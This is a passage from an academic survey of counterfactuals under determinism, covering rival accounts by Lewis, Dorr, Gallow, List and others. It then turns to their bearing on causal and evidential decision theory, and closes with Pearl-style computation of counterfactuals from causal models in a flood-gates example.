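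If the distant past would have been different had the council voted differently, the vote may seem to cause the distant past. Dorr replies that Lewis can't consistently object to this, because Lewis lets the past vary for a short time before the choice and does not think that this involves backward causation. Dorr sees no reason why such dependence should count as causation over a billion years but not over a few minutes. If anything, the long-range dependence is less worrying, because it concerns only microscopic facts. On many accounts, the direction of causation comes from large-scale patterns, so we should be careful about applying that direction to single particles.

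Lewis hoped to avoid the problem by saying that the past would not have been different in any definite way. The driver who turned off the road might have changed lanes in any of several ways, and "she changed lanes in one of these ways" is too disjunctive to count as an event that her turning caused. Dorr doubts that this reply always works, but if it works for Lewis, there is no obvious reason it should not work for Dorr too.

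Dorr accepts a stranger example of dependence without causation. Suppose the universe began in a perfectly mirror-symmetric state and the laws preserve the symmetry. Each of us then has a distant mirror counterpart who does whatever we do. If we keep the laws and the simple fact that the universe began symmetrically, it follows that your counterpart would have raised a hand if you had. Yet neither of you causes the other to do anything. Some philosophers take this result as a reason to distrust Dorr's approach, but he accepts it and concludes again that counterfactual dependence is not enough for causation.

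### An indefinite past

In *The Temporal Asymmetry of Counterfactuals*, Tomkow and Vihvelin defend backtracking more openly. They hold that under determinism, if the world had been different in any respect at any time, it would have been different in some respect at every other time. Their view calls for an explanation of why we still feel that the future depends on the present in a way that the past does not.

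Tomkow and Vihvelin accuse Lewis of confusing two claims about the past. One is that the past is fixed, so that if the present were different, the past would have been exactly as it was. The other is that the past is indefinite, so that it would have been different, but in no specific way. Lewis imagines typing different words today, asks how yesterday would have been different, and finds no clear answer. If the past were fixed, the answer would simply be that yesterday would have been no different. Tomkow and Vihvelin take his uncertainty as evidence that the past is indefinite.

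They also deny that backtracking belongs to a special way of speaking. People who argue about whether John F. Kennedy would have won if he had run for a second term all assume that he would not have been assassinated in 1963, because he had to be alive to run. So "if he had run again, he would have to have not been assassinated" is true in the same conversation. Lewis can allow for this with a long enough transition before the election, but he then has to say how long the transition must be. If it must be long enough to remove whatever would have been different if Kennedy had run, the account uses a counterfactual to explain counterfactuals, which is Goodman's circle again.

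Tomkow and Vihvelin then argue that Lewis's explanation of the fixed past undermines his own procedure. Suppose certain causes, such as the councillors' fear for the crops, guaranteed that the gates would stay shut. If Lewis is right that traces overdetermine their causes, the fear has left so many traces by nine o'clock that a tiny miracle in one brain cannot remove them all. The supposed world then contains traces that guarantee the fear, and therefore shut gates, even though its gates are open. The laws do not allow that combination, yet Lewis needs the supposed world to obey them from the vote onwards. Moving the miracle earlier does not help, because the earlier causes have also left traces. Pruss had denied that traces guarantee their causes, while Tomkow and Vihvelin argue that if they did, Lewis's small miracles would not work.

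Their own account follows what they call Bennett's Simple Theory. We look for lawful worlds where the antecedent is true and compare them with ours only at the time of the antecedent. The pasts of these worlds must differ from ours, perhaps greatly, but we do not have to know how.

This lets them explain a difference between past and future. We can say definitely what would have followed from a change, but rarely what would have led to it. In their example, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window. If she hadn't thrown it, the window would not have broken. But if the window had not broken, she might have kept the rock in her hand, she might have missed, or a passing bird might have deflected the rock. Most events need several causes, and the absence of any one would have prevented the event.

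### Why we leave the past alone

The story about Suzy explains why we cannot say much about a different past, but only on the assumption that the possible pasts are all fairly ordinary. Physics makes this assumption doubtful. Dorr notes that almost all the microscopic states compatible with a present macrostate have histories radically unlike ours, in which much of the past looks like the future played backwards. If only the present has to resemble ours, something else must rule these histories out.

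The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer start from the Past Hypothesis, which says that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy. Roughly, this means that very few microscopic arrangements were compatible with its large-scale state. Albert and Loewer hold fixed this starting macrostate and the macrostate at the time of the choice. They then use the microscopic laws, which work equally well in both directions of time, to assign probabilities to what else would have happened. The past has to connect the low-entropy beginning to the present, with all its records, while no such condition applies at the end of the universe. The asymmetry between past and future therefore comes from the starting state, and the rule for counterfactuals does not have to mention past and future.

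Dorr objects that Albert and Loewer's account holds too little of the past fixed. Suppose Atlantis existed but left no large-scale traces. Nothing in the present macrostate then requires it to have existed, so on their account it is probably true that if you had raised your arm just now, Atlantis would never have existed. The same problem could arise in an inquiry about an unrecorded conversation that both participants have forgotten. Dorr avoids it by holding fixed the whole approximate history up to some time set by the context, whether or not that history left traces. His rule has to distinguish past from future, but he points out that he could define the past as the direction in which entropy was lower.

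Another explanation starts from what people need when they make decisions. In *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, Alison Fernandes (2017) proposes that one thing causes another if deciding on the first for the sake of the second would be good reason to believe the second will happen. A resident who decides to put out sandbags to keep her kitchen dry tomorrow has some reason to expect a dry kitchen. But she cannot usefully decide on anything now for the sake of a dry kitchen last week. Fernandes argues that when people deliberate properly, their decisions are never evidence for past outcomes they are seeking, and she traces this to asymmetries of evidence and entropy.

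This fits well with Dorr's approximate match. Even if the microscopic past would have been different had the council opened the gates, no councillor could have voted for the sake of that difference, because nobody knows which arrangement of particles goes with which vote. Ignoring the difference is therefore harmless in ordinary decisions, but it can matter in bets designed to exploit it, which a later section discusses.

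### Keeping both and giving up Closure

Gallow wants to say both that no law would have been broken and that the universe would have begun in the same state. He reasons that the council's vote causally influences neither the laws nor the universe's initial state, and that a causal counterfactual holds fixed whatever its antecedent does not causally influence.

To make this precise, he uses causal models, which consist of variables and equations that represent how some variables influence others. Let *V* be 1 if the council votes to open the gates and 0 if it does not, and let *M* be 1 if a law is broken and 0 if none is. To find out what would have happened if the council had voted to open the gates, we set *V* to 1, remove any equation that determined *V*, and work out the other variables. If the vote does not influence *M*, *M* keeps its actual value of 0, so no law would have been broken.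 A separate model, with a variable *C* for whether the universe began in its actual state, similarly implies that it would have begun in that state.

But Lewis thinks that the closest worlds with a different vote contain a miracle, so the equation *M* = *V* might seem to describe an influence. Gallow answers that we must also consider other ways the council could have kept the gates shut, perhaps after a slightly longer discussion. If we reach those worlds by miracles too, a law is broken in them although the vote is the same, so *M* does not follow from *V*. If we use Dorr's worlds instead, no law is broken whatever the vote, and the initial state can vary even when the vote does not. In either case, the vote influences neither the laws nor the initial state.

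Gallow has an independent reason for requiring several worlds with the same vote. If we looked only at the actual world, an earlier event would count as enough to determine a later one whenever the later one would not have happened without it. For example, the birth of Jesus would count as enough to determine the Defenestration of Prague, even though slight differences in his birth or childhood could have completely changed the next sixteen centuries.

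Gallow's theory does not settle whether the laws and the initial state would *both* have been the same. A model that settled this would need *V*, *M* and *C* together, but these variables cannot vary independently, because the gates must stay shut if no law is broken and the initial state is the actual one. Gallow excludes such models for the same reason that he excludes one in which playing poker causes someone to play cards. He also gives up Closure, which would let us combine the separate answers about the laws and the initial state and infer that the gates would have been both open and shut.

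Gallow compares this with a coin that you could have tossed but did not. It did not land heads, and it did not land tails. There is nothing you could have done such that it would have landed heads, and the same goes for tails. But if you had tossed it, it would have landed one way or the other. So two facts can each be outside your control while their combination is not. The example is helpful about control, but it gives less support to rejecting Closure, because nobody believes both that the coin would not have landed heads if tossed and that it would not have landed tails if tossed, whereas he accepts both of his claims about the council.

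Schwarz (2023), in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, raises eleven objections, several of which Gallow answered in the comments. One concerns someone who declines to bet on heads and then sees the coin land heads. Gallow's theory implies that she would have won if she had bet. But suppose the tosser flipped the coin hard with his right hand, and would have flipped it gently with his left if she had bet. The toss would then have been entirely different, so it is far from clear that she would have won. Gallow replied that the simple model is incorrect here because the bet influences the coin. Schwarz then supposed that both hands give the same probabilities for the coin's speed and spin, and still thought the theory gave the wrong answer.

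Another of Schwarz's objections applies more directly to the flood inquiry. A dam bursts and sweeps cars off a road. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, nobody would have died. But if we hold fixed that the cars had driven onto the road a minute earlier, we also have to say that there would have been an inquiry into how they vanished. Similarly, when we ask what would have happened if the gates had been open at midnight, we do not want to hold fixed that no crew had gone out to open them. Gallow suggested that the variables we normally use carry presuppositions that exclude these combinations, but Schwarz was not persuaded.

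His most serious objection is that two correct models of parts of the world ought to fit into a larger one. Gallow replied that current models cannot handle overlapping variables and that it would be worthwhile to develop ones that can. But if somebody does, setting the vote to "open" in the larger model will have to yield a broken law, a different initial state or an impossible combination. Each of these already has defenders. Gallow's proposal was attractive because it seemed to avoid all three, but for now it does so by leaving the combined question unanswered.

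### Forks at a higher level

*Special-science counterfactuals* (List 2022) keeps the laws, the past and Closure by changing the level of description. Counterfactuals about councils, patients or interest rates belong to special sciences such as psychology, medicine and economics. List argues that we should evaluate them using the states and laws of those sciences, which may leave several futures open even if the laws of physics do not.

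In a simple version of his idea, suppose that two physical histories, *a* and *b*, differ only in the positions of a few molecules until nine o'clock. The laws of physics are deterministic, and under them *a* leads to shut gates and *b* to open ones. But at the higher level of psychology, the two histories are identical until nine, with the same councillors, worries and forecast. So that single psychological history can continue in two ways, even though no physical history branches.

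In List's formal account, a function σ takes each physical state to the higher-level state it produces. Many physical states can produce the same higher-level state. A higher-level history is possible if some lawful physical history produces it, and it is indeterministic if another possible history shares an initial stretch with it and then diverges at a fork. To evaluate a counterfactual, we go back to a fork from which the antecedent could have come true and check whether the consequent holds in the histories where the antecedent does come true. These histories obey the higher-level laws and match the actual higher-level past exactly up to the fork.

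The latest fork is not always the right one. If someone had stolen List's bag yesterday, the theft would presumably have happened on a cramped bus in the afternoon, even if one just before midnight was also possible. So he still needs a way to choose among the forks, much as Lewis needs a way to decide how long the transition should be.

Some scientists would say that these forks reflect only our ignorance of what the molecules are doing. List replies that whether the world is deterministic depends on the level at which we describe it. He thinks that if our best theories of human behaviour treat several options as open, we should take this as seriously as indeterminism in physics.

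List and Dorr agree more than their labels suggest. In the example, *a* and *b* match approximately until nine, and List counts them as having the same past because he ignores their microscopic differences. The two views differ when a claim mixes levels. In Frank's case, we suppose that someone brought him a glass of water, which is an ordinary human action, and ask whether a law of physics would still have been true. We can't answer at the human level, where there is a fork, because the law isn't part of that level's description. If we evaluate the claim at the physical level, there is no fork, so we again have to choose between keeping the past and keeping the laws. List's proposal therefore works best for claims that stay at one level, such as the residents' claim about the gates and the flooded streets.

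### When later events affect earlier ones

Everyone discussed so far is trying to explain why an ordinary choice does not affect the large-scale past, but in a time-travel story a choice can affect it. Suppose that on Tuesday morning, after the flood, a clerk uses a machine to send a warning back to Monday evening. A councillor finds the warning on her desk before the vote and ignores it. What would have happened if the clerk had not sent it?

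If we hold history fixed until Tuesday morning, the warning would still have been on the councillor's desk, even though nobody would ever have sent it. That is clearly wrong, since she had it only because the clerk sent it. So we cannot require every difference to come after, or just before, the supposed choice. Lewis himself thought such stories were logically possible.

Gallow's rule gives the right answer because sending the warning influences whether it arrives, so we do not hold its arrival fixed. Rules that keep the laws can also give the right answer. If the laws of the story allow a warning to arrive only when someone sends it, no lawful history has the warning arrive on Monday unless the clerk acts on Tuesday, so we have to go back to before it arrived.

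Dorr restricted his original argument to "normal" people to exclude time travellers. He acknowledges that his conclusion groups normal people in deterministic worlds with time travellers, because the distant past would have been different if the normal people had acted differently. But the clerk could send her warning for its effect on Monday, whereas a councillor has no such use for the microscopic differences in the past that would have accompanied a different vote.

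## Choosing when the past already settles the choice

A bet could make a councillor care about microscopic differences in the past. If her winnings depend on the exact state of the early universe, or on whether a law of nature has exceptions, she needs to know whether that would have been different if she had chosen differently. Lewis and Dorr give opposite answers, and each answer can lead to a choice that looks foolish.

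### Effects and signs

Allan Gibbard and William Harper stated causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects, in terms of counterfactuals in 1978, and Stalnaker proposed a similar version. In Gallow's notation, the utility of an act *x* is

*U*(*x*) = Σ Pr(*x* □→ *o*) × *D*(*o*)

The sum covers every possible outcome *o*. The expression *x* □→ *o* means "if the agent did *x*, *o* would result". Pr is the probability she gives to that conditional, and *D*(*o*) measures how much she wants *o*. If a council is 80 per cent sure that opening the gates would save the town and ruin the crops, that outcome gets a weight of 0.8.

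Evidential decision theory instead weights each outcome by Pr(*o* | *x*), its probability given that the agent does *x*. The two weights differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. For example, Fusco (2023) points out in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* that learning you own a Rolex is good evidence that you are rich, but buying one makes you poorer.

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, brings the two theories into conflict. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a very reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that one, and otherwise left it empty. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, supposes you are 99 per cent confident that she was right, whichever you choose. The evidential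 values are then:

- Opaque box alone: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So by evidential decision theory you should leave the $1,000 behind. Causal decision theorists reply that your choice cannot change what the predictor did yesterday. If *q* is your probability that the million is there, the opaque box alone is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, so they conclude that you should take both.

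### Two bets

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised several bets that pose problems for causal decision theory under determinism. Gallow adapts two of them. In both, the agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and must choose between bet *a* and bet *b*. In the first, she is also certain that no miracle ever happens. In the second, she is certain that the universe began in a particular state, *c*.

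| | No miracle (or initial state *c*) | A miracle (or another initial state) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet *a* | $10 | $0 |
| Bet *b* | $1 | $11 |

She is certain that she will get $10 if she takes *a* and $1 if she takes *b*. Taking *b* therefore seems to throw away $9.

Consider the bet on a miracle under Lewis's rule, on which a different choice would have required a small miracle. Suppose she in fact takes *a*:

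- There is no miracle, so *a* pays $10.
- If she had taken *b*, there would have been a miracle, so *b* would have paid $11.

Now suppose she in fact takes *b*:

- There is no miracle, so *b* pays $1.
- If she had taken *a*, there would have been a miracle, so *a* would have paid nothing.

In both cases *b* comes out a dollar ahead. It makes no difference that she does not yet know which bet she will take. If *p* is her probability of taking *a*, and we measure desirability in dollars, then

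*U*(*a*) = 10*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 10*p*

*U*(*b*) = 11*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 10*p* + 1

So by causal decision theory she should take *b*, although it pays well only if a miracle occurs and she is certain that none will.

Dorr's rule gives the right answer here. No law would have been broken whichever bet she took, so *a* is worth $10 and *b* is worth $1. But his rule goes wrong on the bet about the past. If she takes *a* and the universe began in state *c*, it would have begun in a slightly different state if she had taken *b*, and *b* would have paid $11. If she takes *b*, the same reasoning implies that *a* would have paid nothing. These figures are the same as before, so Dorr's rule wrongly implies that she should take *b*. Lewis's rule handles this bet correctly because it keeps the initial state fixed.

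Accepting Triviality would be worse than either option. Triviality is the conclusion that every truth would still have been true whatever anyone did. Gallow points out that every act would then have the same utility, so no choice would ever be irrational.

Leaving counterfactuals out of the formula does not help either. In *Causal decision theory and determinism*, Pruss (2010) imagines Fred, who knows everything causally upstream of your choice, and asks how good the news of each act would be to him. Under determinism, Fred already knows which act you will choose. The value of the other act is undefined, because it is an expectation conditional on something impossible given what he knows.

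In his 2014 post *Decision-making under determinism*, Wolfgang Schwarz traces the difficulty to the way facts that are each outside our control can together settle something that seems to be within our control. Gallow illustrated the same feature with the untossed coin.

### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that a very wide class of theories, including both theories above, cannot handle all such bets. These theories value an act by averaging the values of its possible results, weighted by the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she does it. A version of causal decision theory that handles all such bets would have to value acts in some other way.

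Let *D* be the claim that certain deterministic laws hold without exception, and suppose the agent thinks *D* more likely than not. Let *H* be the claim that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with *D*, entails that she raises her hand now. She is certain that she can influence neither. Elga gives her two decisions:

- *Betting on the laws.* She endorses *D* by raising her hand or denies it by leaving her hand down, and she cares only about being right. It seems obvious that she should raise it.
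- *Newcomb on the past.* She greatly wants *H* to be true, which is worth *M* to her, and slightly prefers to leave her hand down, which is worth *T*. Since she cannot influence *H*, leaving her hand down gains her *T* either way, just as taking both boxes gains $1,000. Anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has the same reason to leave her hand down here.

The table gives her probabilities on the supposition that she does each act.

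| | *H* and *D* | *H* without *D* | *D* without *H* | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises her hand | *a* | *b* | 0 | *c* |
| Leaves it down | 0 | *d* | *e* | *f* |

The zeros are there because, if *D* is true, she raises her hand exactly when *H* is true. In the first decision, raising her hand is right with probability *a*, and leaving it down is right with probability *d* + *f*. So the theory must make *a* greater than *d* + *f*, and therefore greater than *d*. In the second decision, raising her hand is worth *M*(*a* + *b*), and leaving it down is worth *Md* + *T*. For leaving it down to be worth more however large *M* is compared with *T*, *a* + *b* must be at most *d*. Then *a* is also at most *d*, which contradicts the first result.

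Lewis's rule gives the wrong answer in the first decision and Dorr's in the second. Elga proves that no other rule for supposing an act within the same framework avoids both problems. We have to give up one of the two verdicts or the framework itself. Elga, a causal decision theorist, admits that he would rather keep all three.

### Whether the agent has a decision to make

In a 2016 review of Ahmed's book, the philosopher James Joyce defended the causal verdict in one of these cases. Kment describes a version in which the agent is highly confident that a deterministic principle *L* is a law. If a certain claim about yesterday is true, she wins $10 by raising her arm and $1 by leaving it down. If the claim is false, she loses $1 by raising it and $10 by leaving it down. But *L* and the claim together entail that she won't raise her arm, while *L* and the claim's falsehood entail that she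 will. So if *L* is true, she will lose $1 if she raises her arm and win $1 if she leaves it down.

Joyce thinks that if *L* is true, the agent does not really face a choice, because the past and the laws leave her only one option. She should therefore compare her options assuming *L* is false. Both are then open to her, and raising her arm pays more whether or not the claim about yesterday is true.

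Joyce does not think that determinists must regard all their choices as unreal. McNamara (2024) reports in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that Joyce, in conversation, traced the trouble to special features of certain decision problems. Even so, Kment doubts that being determined by the past stops an action from being a real decision, since the past could have determined that the agent would make one.

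Kment also shows how costly ignoring the deterministic possibilities could be. Suppose you are almost certain that determinism is true. A bet on determinism wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. A bet against determinism loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. If you ought to consider only the indeterministic possibilities, you ought to bet against determinism to win a dollar, even though you are almost certain to lose a million. Joyce did not discuss this bet, so he might restrict his reply to exclude it, but he would need a reason to do so.

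### Whether the cases are too strange

Dorr replies that people could face such bets only in situations so odd that we should not trust our judgements about them. His rule causes trouble only when somebody cares about microscopic facts, as Lavinia did when she staked her career on what the first million years of history entail about her lectern. Elga suggests that a defender of Dorr's approach could similarly accept the odd verdict in Newcomb on the past, because few people care strongly about the exact state of the world in 1900.

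This is a fair point about ordinary decisions, such as whether to open the gates, where both rules give the same utilities. It is also fair about Gallow's bet on the past, in which the agent somehow knows the exact initial state of the universe.

But Kment describes a bet that needs no such knowledge. It has the same payoffs as Joyce's case, but the bet is on the claim that the laws of nature, together with the state the universe was actually in at noon yesterday, guarantee that the agent leaves her arm down. If she is certain of determinism, she knows that she will lose $1 by raising her arm and win $1 by leaving it down. On Dorr's rule, yesterday would have been slightly different if she had acted differently. But the claim is about yesterday as it actually was, and the laws would have been the same, so the claim would have had the same truth value whatever she did. Raising her arm therefore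 has the higher utility, because it pays more whether the claim is true or false. The case requires only that she believes in determinism and wants money, and anyone who accepts determinism can settle the bet by watching her arm.

### Leaving out what the laws exclude

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, accept the counterfactuals but argue that some are irrelevant to choice. Their example is Simone, who believes in determinism and can bet on a proposition about the past that she thinks is 99 per cent likely. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that, if the proposition is true, it and the laws of nature determine that she does not bet. On Lewis's rule, betting has a utility of 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10, or about $9,900. Yet the laws allow her to bet only if the proposition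 is false, in which case she loses $10.

On their "selective" theory, Simone first sets aside any combination of an act and a state of the world that she knows would break a law. She then rescales her probabilities for the remaining combinations and calculates as usual. This excludes winning the car, so betting is worth −$10 and declining is worth nothing. In everyday choices, even a convinced determinist does not know which outcomes the laws exclude, so she sets nothing aside and the theory gives the same answer as ordinary causal decision theory. Some causal decision theorists would advise Simone to bet. Sandgren and Williamson reply that this is wishful thinking, because she could win only if the laws were different.

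The selective theory does not solve the bet on the laws. In a later paper, *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Sandgren and Williamson offered two ways to deal with that case. As Kment describes them, one lets the closest world be an impossible one that keeps both the past and the laws, and the other denies that the bet is a real decision. Kment objects that two such similar puzzles should not need separate solutions. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that the selective theory always recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as Sandgren and Williamson want it to.

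Kment's strongest counterexample adds a coin that was tossed yesterday, with a 40 per cent chance of heads, and whose result the agent has not seen. Let *P* be the claim that the past and the laws determine that she leaves her arm down. Raising her arm wins $1 if *P* is true or the coin landed heads. Leaving it down wins $1 if *P* is true and the coin landed tails. Either act could lawfully win or lose, depending on the coin, so the selective theory sets nothing aside and holds both *P* and the coin fixed. This makes raising her arm worth 0.6 × Pr(*P*) + 0.4 and leaving it down worth 0.6 × Pr(*P*). But her probability of winning is 0.4 if she raises her arm, because *P* is then false and she needs heads, and 0.6 if she leaves it down, because *P* is then true and she needs tails.

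### A mixture of the two theories

Kment proposes judging each act on the assumption that the facts beyond our influence leave it open. We first discard every possibility in which the past and the laws rule the act out, and then calculate as causal decision theorists do. If we are certain that the past and the laws settle what we do, the remaining possibilities are exactly those in which we do the act, and the result matches evidential decision theory. If we are certain that they leave every option open, we discard nothing, and the result matches causal decision theory. In intermediate cases, the act's utility is a weighted average of the utilities the two theories give it.

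This handles the coin case and both of Ahmed's main bets, but it has a surprising consequence for Newcomb's problem. Suppose you think the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, and that the past gives one of your choices a 99.99 per cent chance without guaranteeing it. Taking the opaque box alone is then worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If you become certain that the past fully determines your choice, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000, so taking one box becomes the better choice. Kment replies that this sudden change is reasonable because the relevant conditional probabilities also change suddenly. That explains the change, but it is still hard to believe that the last hundredth of a per cent should matter so much.

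The theory can also recommend denying a law that you think is probably true. In Kment's example, there is a 60 per cent chance that *L* is true and determines that you deny it, a 10 per cent chance that *L* is true and determines that you assert it, and a 30 per cent chance that *L* is false and your choice is open. When you consider asserting *L*, you discard the first possibility, and the probability that you would be right is 10/40, or a quarter. When you consider denying it, you discard the second, and the probability is 30/90, or a third. So you should deny *L*, although you are 70 per cent confident that it is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection. But the probability that *L* is true given that you assert it is also 70 per cent, so an evidential decision theorist would assert it.

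### Changing one's mind about what one will do

Fusco accepts Elga's algebra but denies that it refutes causal decision theory. Elga's proof assumes that the agent uses the same probabilities in both decisions. The agent may start with the same ones, but as she deliberates she becomes more confident that she will do a particular act, and this changes her view of what the laws imply or what a predictor would have predicted.

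In Fusco's illustration, you live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. You start 75 per cent confident that she predicted you would stay. Staying is then worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75, so you lean towards staying, become more confident that she predicted this, and stay. In a separate problem, another predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay, and there is $5 in Secaucus whatever she expected. Going is always worth $5 more, so you go, and become confident that she predicted you would.

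The same starting probabilities lead to both choices, although no single set of final probabilities would justify both. If you face the two problems at once, their payoffs add up to those of a third problem. In that problem, neither act is better under every possible prediction, so causal decision theorists have no fixed view on which act to choose.

Fusco's reply shows that Elga's proof does not by itself establish that no causal decision theorist can make both choices. But it does not answer the problem that Gallow's bets raise for Lewis's and Dorr's rules. In those bets, *b* is ahead by a dollar for every value of *p*, so the agent's confidence that she will take *a* makes no difference. Fusco's reply therefore has to be combined with a different account of what would have happened.

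### Changing the counterfactuals

Gallow would keep the utility formula and apply his own theory of counterfactuals, which holds both the laws and the initial state fixed. So *a* is worth $10 and *b* is worth $1 in both bets, and the agent should take *a*. But this theory requires giving up Closure, and that could matter if a bet's payout depended on whether the laws *and* the initial state would both have been the same.

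McNamara thinks that what we hold fixed depends on which question is salient. When somebody offers a bet on whether *L* is a law, the salient question is whether *L* is true, so we should consider only worlds that agree with ours about *L*. The agent then wins a bet on *L* if *L* is true, so she should take it if she is confident of *L*. McNamara argues that this approach also gives the right answer to Ahmed's bet on the past and explains why it sounds false that Frank's career would have been a mistake if someone had brought him water.

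Elga had suggested exploring this kind of theory, but warned that it would be hard to give a general rule for what to hold fixed in each decision, especially when a decision combines a bet on the laws with a bet on the past. To use the theory, an agent also needs a way to tell which question is salient. Otherwise somebody could change what she ought to do just by describing the same bet differently.

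### The price of following the evidence

Evidential decision theorists don't need these repairs, because their formula contains no counterfactuals. Given that the agent takes *a*, she is certain to get $10, and given that she takes *b*, she is certain to get $1. These theorists give the same straightforward advice to Simone and to the agent in the coin case.

Newcomb's problem shows a drawback of evidential decision theory. Suppose you could look inside the opaque box before choosing. Whether you found $1 million or nothing, you would want to take both boxes. Kment sets out an argument that you should follow the advice you know this better-informed self would give, but evidential decision theorists have to reject it. They can point out that people who take one box usually leave much richer. Sandgren and Williamson reply, in defense of causal decision theory, that this is irrelevant, since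 those people would have been $1,000 richer still if they had taken both. A later section discusses the same dispute in cases where the predictor can read the agent's program.

A council could face a more ordinary version of the problem. If councils usually open their flood gates only when the river is already dangerously high, open gates are a sign that a flood is likely. A council that followed evidential decision theory and did not know the height of its river might then keep the gates shut because opening them would be evidence of a flood, even if opening them would lower the water whatever its height.

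## Computing a counterfactual from a causal model

A structural causal model, the kind that Gallow used for the council's vote, distinguishes what open gates indicate from what opening them would cause. Each of its equations gives one variable as a function of its direct causes and of unobserved background variables, whose values are set outside the model. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the usual method for computing counterfactuals from such a model. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) added a method that leaves every equation unchanged.

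A small model of the flooded town has three background variables, which are independent of one another:

- *S* = 1 if a storm makes the river dangerously high (probability 0.2).
- *N* = 1 if the forecast is wrong (probability 0.1).
- *O* = 1 if the council overrides the forecast (probability 0.05).

Three equations then determine the forecast *F*, the gates *C* and the flood *D*:

- *F* = *S* if *N* = 0, and *F* = 1 − *S* if *N* = 1. A value of 1 is a flood warning.
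- *C* = *F* if *O* = 0, and *C* = 1 − *F* if *O* = 1. A value of 1 means that the gates are open.
- *D* = 1 if *S* = 1 and *C* = 0. Otherwise *D* = 0 and the town stays dry.

On the night of the flood there was no warning, the gates stayed shut and the town flooded, so *F* = 0, *C* = 0 and *D* = 1.

### Infer, replace, recompute

Pearl's method has three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction:

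1. *Infer the background variables from what happened.* The town flooded, so there was a storm and *S* = 1. The forecast missed it, so *N* = 1. The council followed the forecast, so *O* = 0.
2. *Replace the equation of the choice.* We delete the equation for *C* and write *C* = 1 instead. This is an intervention.
3. *Recompute everything else.* *S* and *N* have not changed, so *F* is still 0. With the gates open, *D* = 0.

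So if the council had opened the gates, the forecast would have been the same and the town would have stayed dry. The second step is a small miracle in Lewis's sense, since one equation fails while the background stays the same. Pearl preferred interventions to miracles because the modeller can state exactly which part of the model an intervention changes. This is possible partly because the modeller has left things out. The model here has no variable for the crew's drive to the gates, so nobody has to decide how long before midnight the counterfactual world starts to differ from the actual one.

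The first step distinguishes a counterfactual from two easier questions. If someone sees open gates and knows nothing else about the night, the probability of a storm is about 0.61, because open gates usually follow a warning. If the council instead opened the gates on a random night without looking at the forecast, the probability would be 0.2, since opening gates does not cause storms. For a counterfactual about the night of the flood, the probability is 1, because the flood shows that there was a storm. Pearl calls seeing, doing and imagining the rungs of a "ladder of causation", and questions on each rung need more data or stronger assumptions than those on the rung below.

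Sometimes the evidence is consistent with more than one background. Suppose the record of the forecast has been lost and the inquiry knows only that the gates were shut and the town flooded. Either the forecast missed the storm and the council followed it, which has a prior probability of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.019, or the council overrode a correct warning, which has a prior probability of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.009. The probability that the forecast missed the storm is therefore 0.019/0.028, or about 0.68. We carry out the other two steps for each possibility and weight the results by probability. Opening the gates prevents the flood in both, but the inquiry cannot be sure whether the council would have gone against the forecast by opening them.

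### The twin network

In 1994, Alexander Balke and Pearl combined the three steps in a single diagram, the twin network. It contains two copies of the town's model, one for what happened and one for the supposed world, with arrows running from causes to effects. Each copy has its own variables for the forecast, the gates and the flood, but both receive arrows from the same *S*, *N* and *O*. In the supposed copy, we erase the arrows into the gates and set the gates to open.

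We can then enter the known facts in the actual copy and use ordinary probability calculations to find what follows in the other copy. The evidence passes through the background they share, so we do not need to compute and store an updated distribution for that background first. The diagram also shows that an intervention can change only variables downstream of the choice. For example, both forecasts depend only on *S* and *N*, so they must be equal.

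### Keeping every equation

In the backtracking version, the supposed world has the same equations as ours but its own background values, *S*\*, *N*\* and *O*\*. Since the equation for the gates still holds, the gates can be open only if at least one background value differs from ours.

There may be many such backgrounds, so the modeller has to say how plausible each one is. Let *u* be the actual background and *u*\* the supposed one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues introduce a "backtracking conditional", *P*ᴮ(*u*\* | *u*), which gives the probability of each supposed background given the actual one, before we take account of any evidence. Multiplying it by the prior probability of *u* gives a joint distribution over both worlds. We then proceed as follows:

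1. Keep only the pairs in which *u* produces what happened and *u*\* produces what we are supposing, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1.
2. Add up the probabilities of the pairs that share the same *u*\*.
3. Use the unchanged equations to compute the rest of the supposed world.

In the flood example, the evidence shows that the actual background was a storm, a forecast error and no override. The gates open under four possible backgrounds. The simplest method weights each of these by its prior probability, which amounts to redrawing all three background variables without regard to what actually happened.

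| Supposed background | Forecast *F*\* | Prior probability | Variables changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, correct forecast, no override | 1 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.171 | *N* |
| No storm, false alarm, no override | 1 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.076 | *S* |
| No storm, correct forecast, override | 0 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.036 | *S*, *N* and *O* |
| Storm, missed by forecast, override | 0 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001 | *O* |

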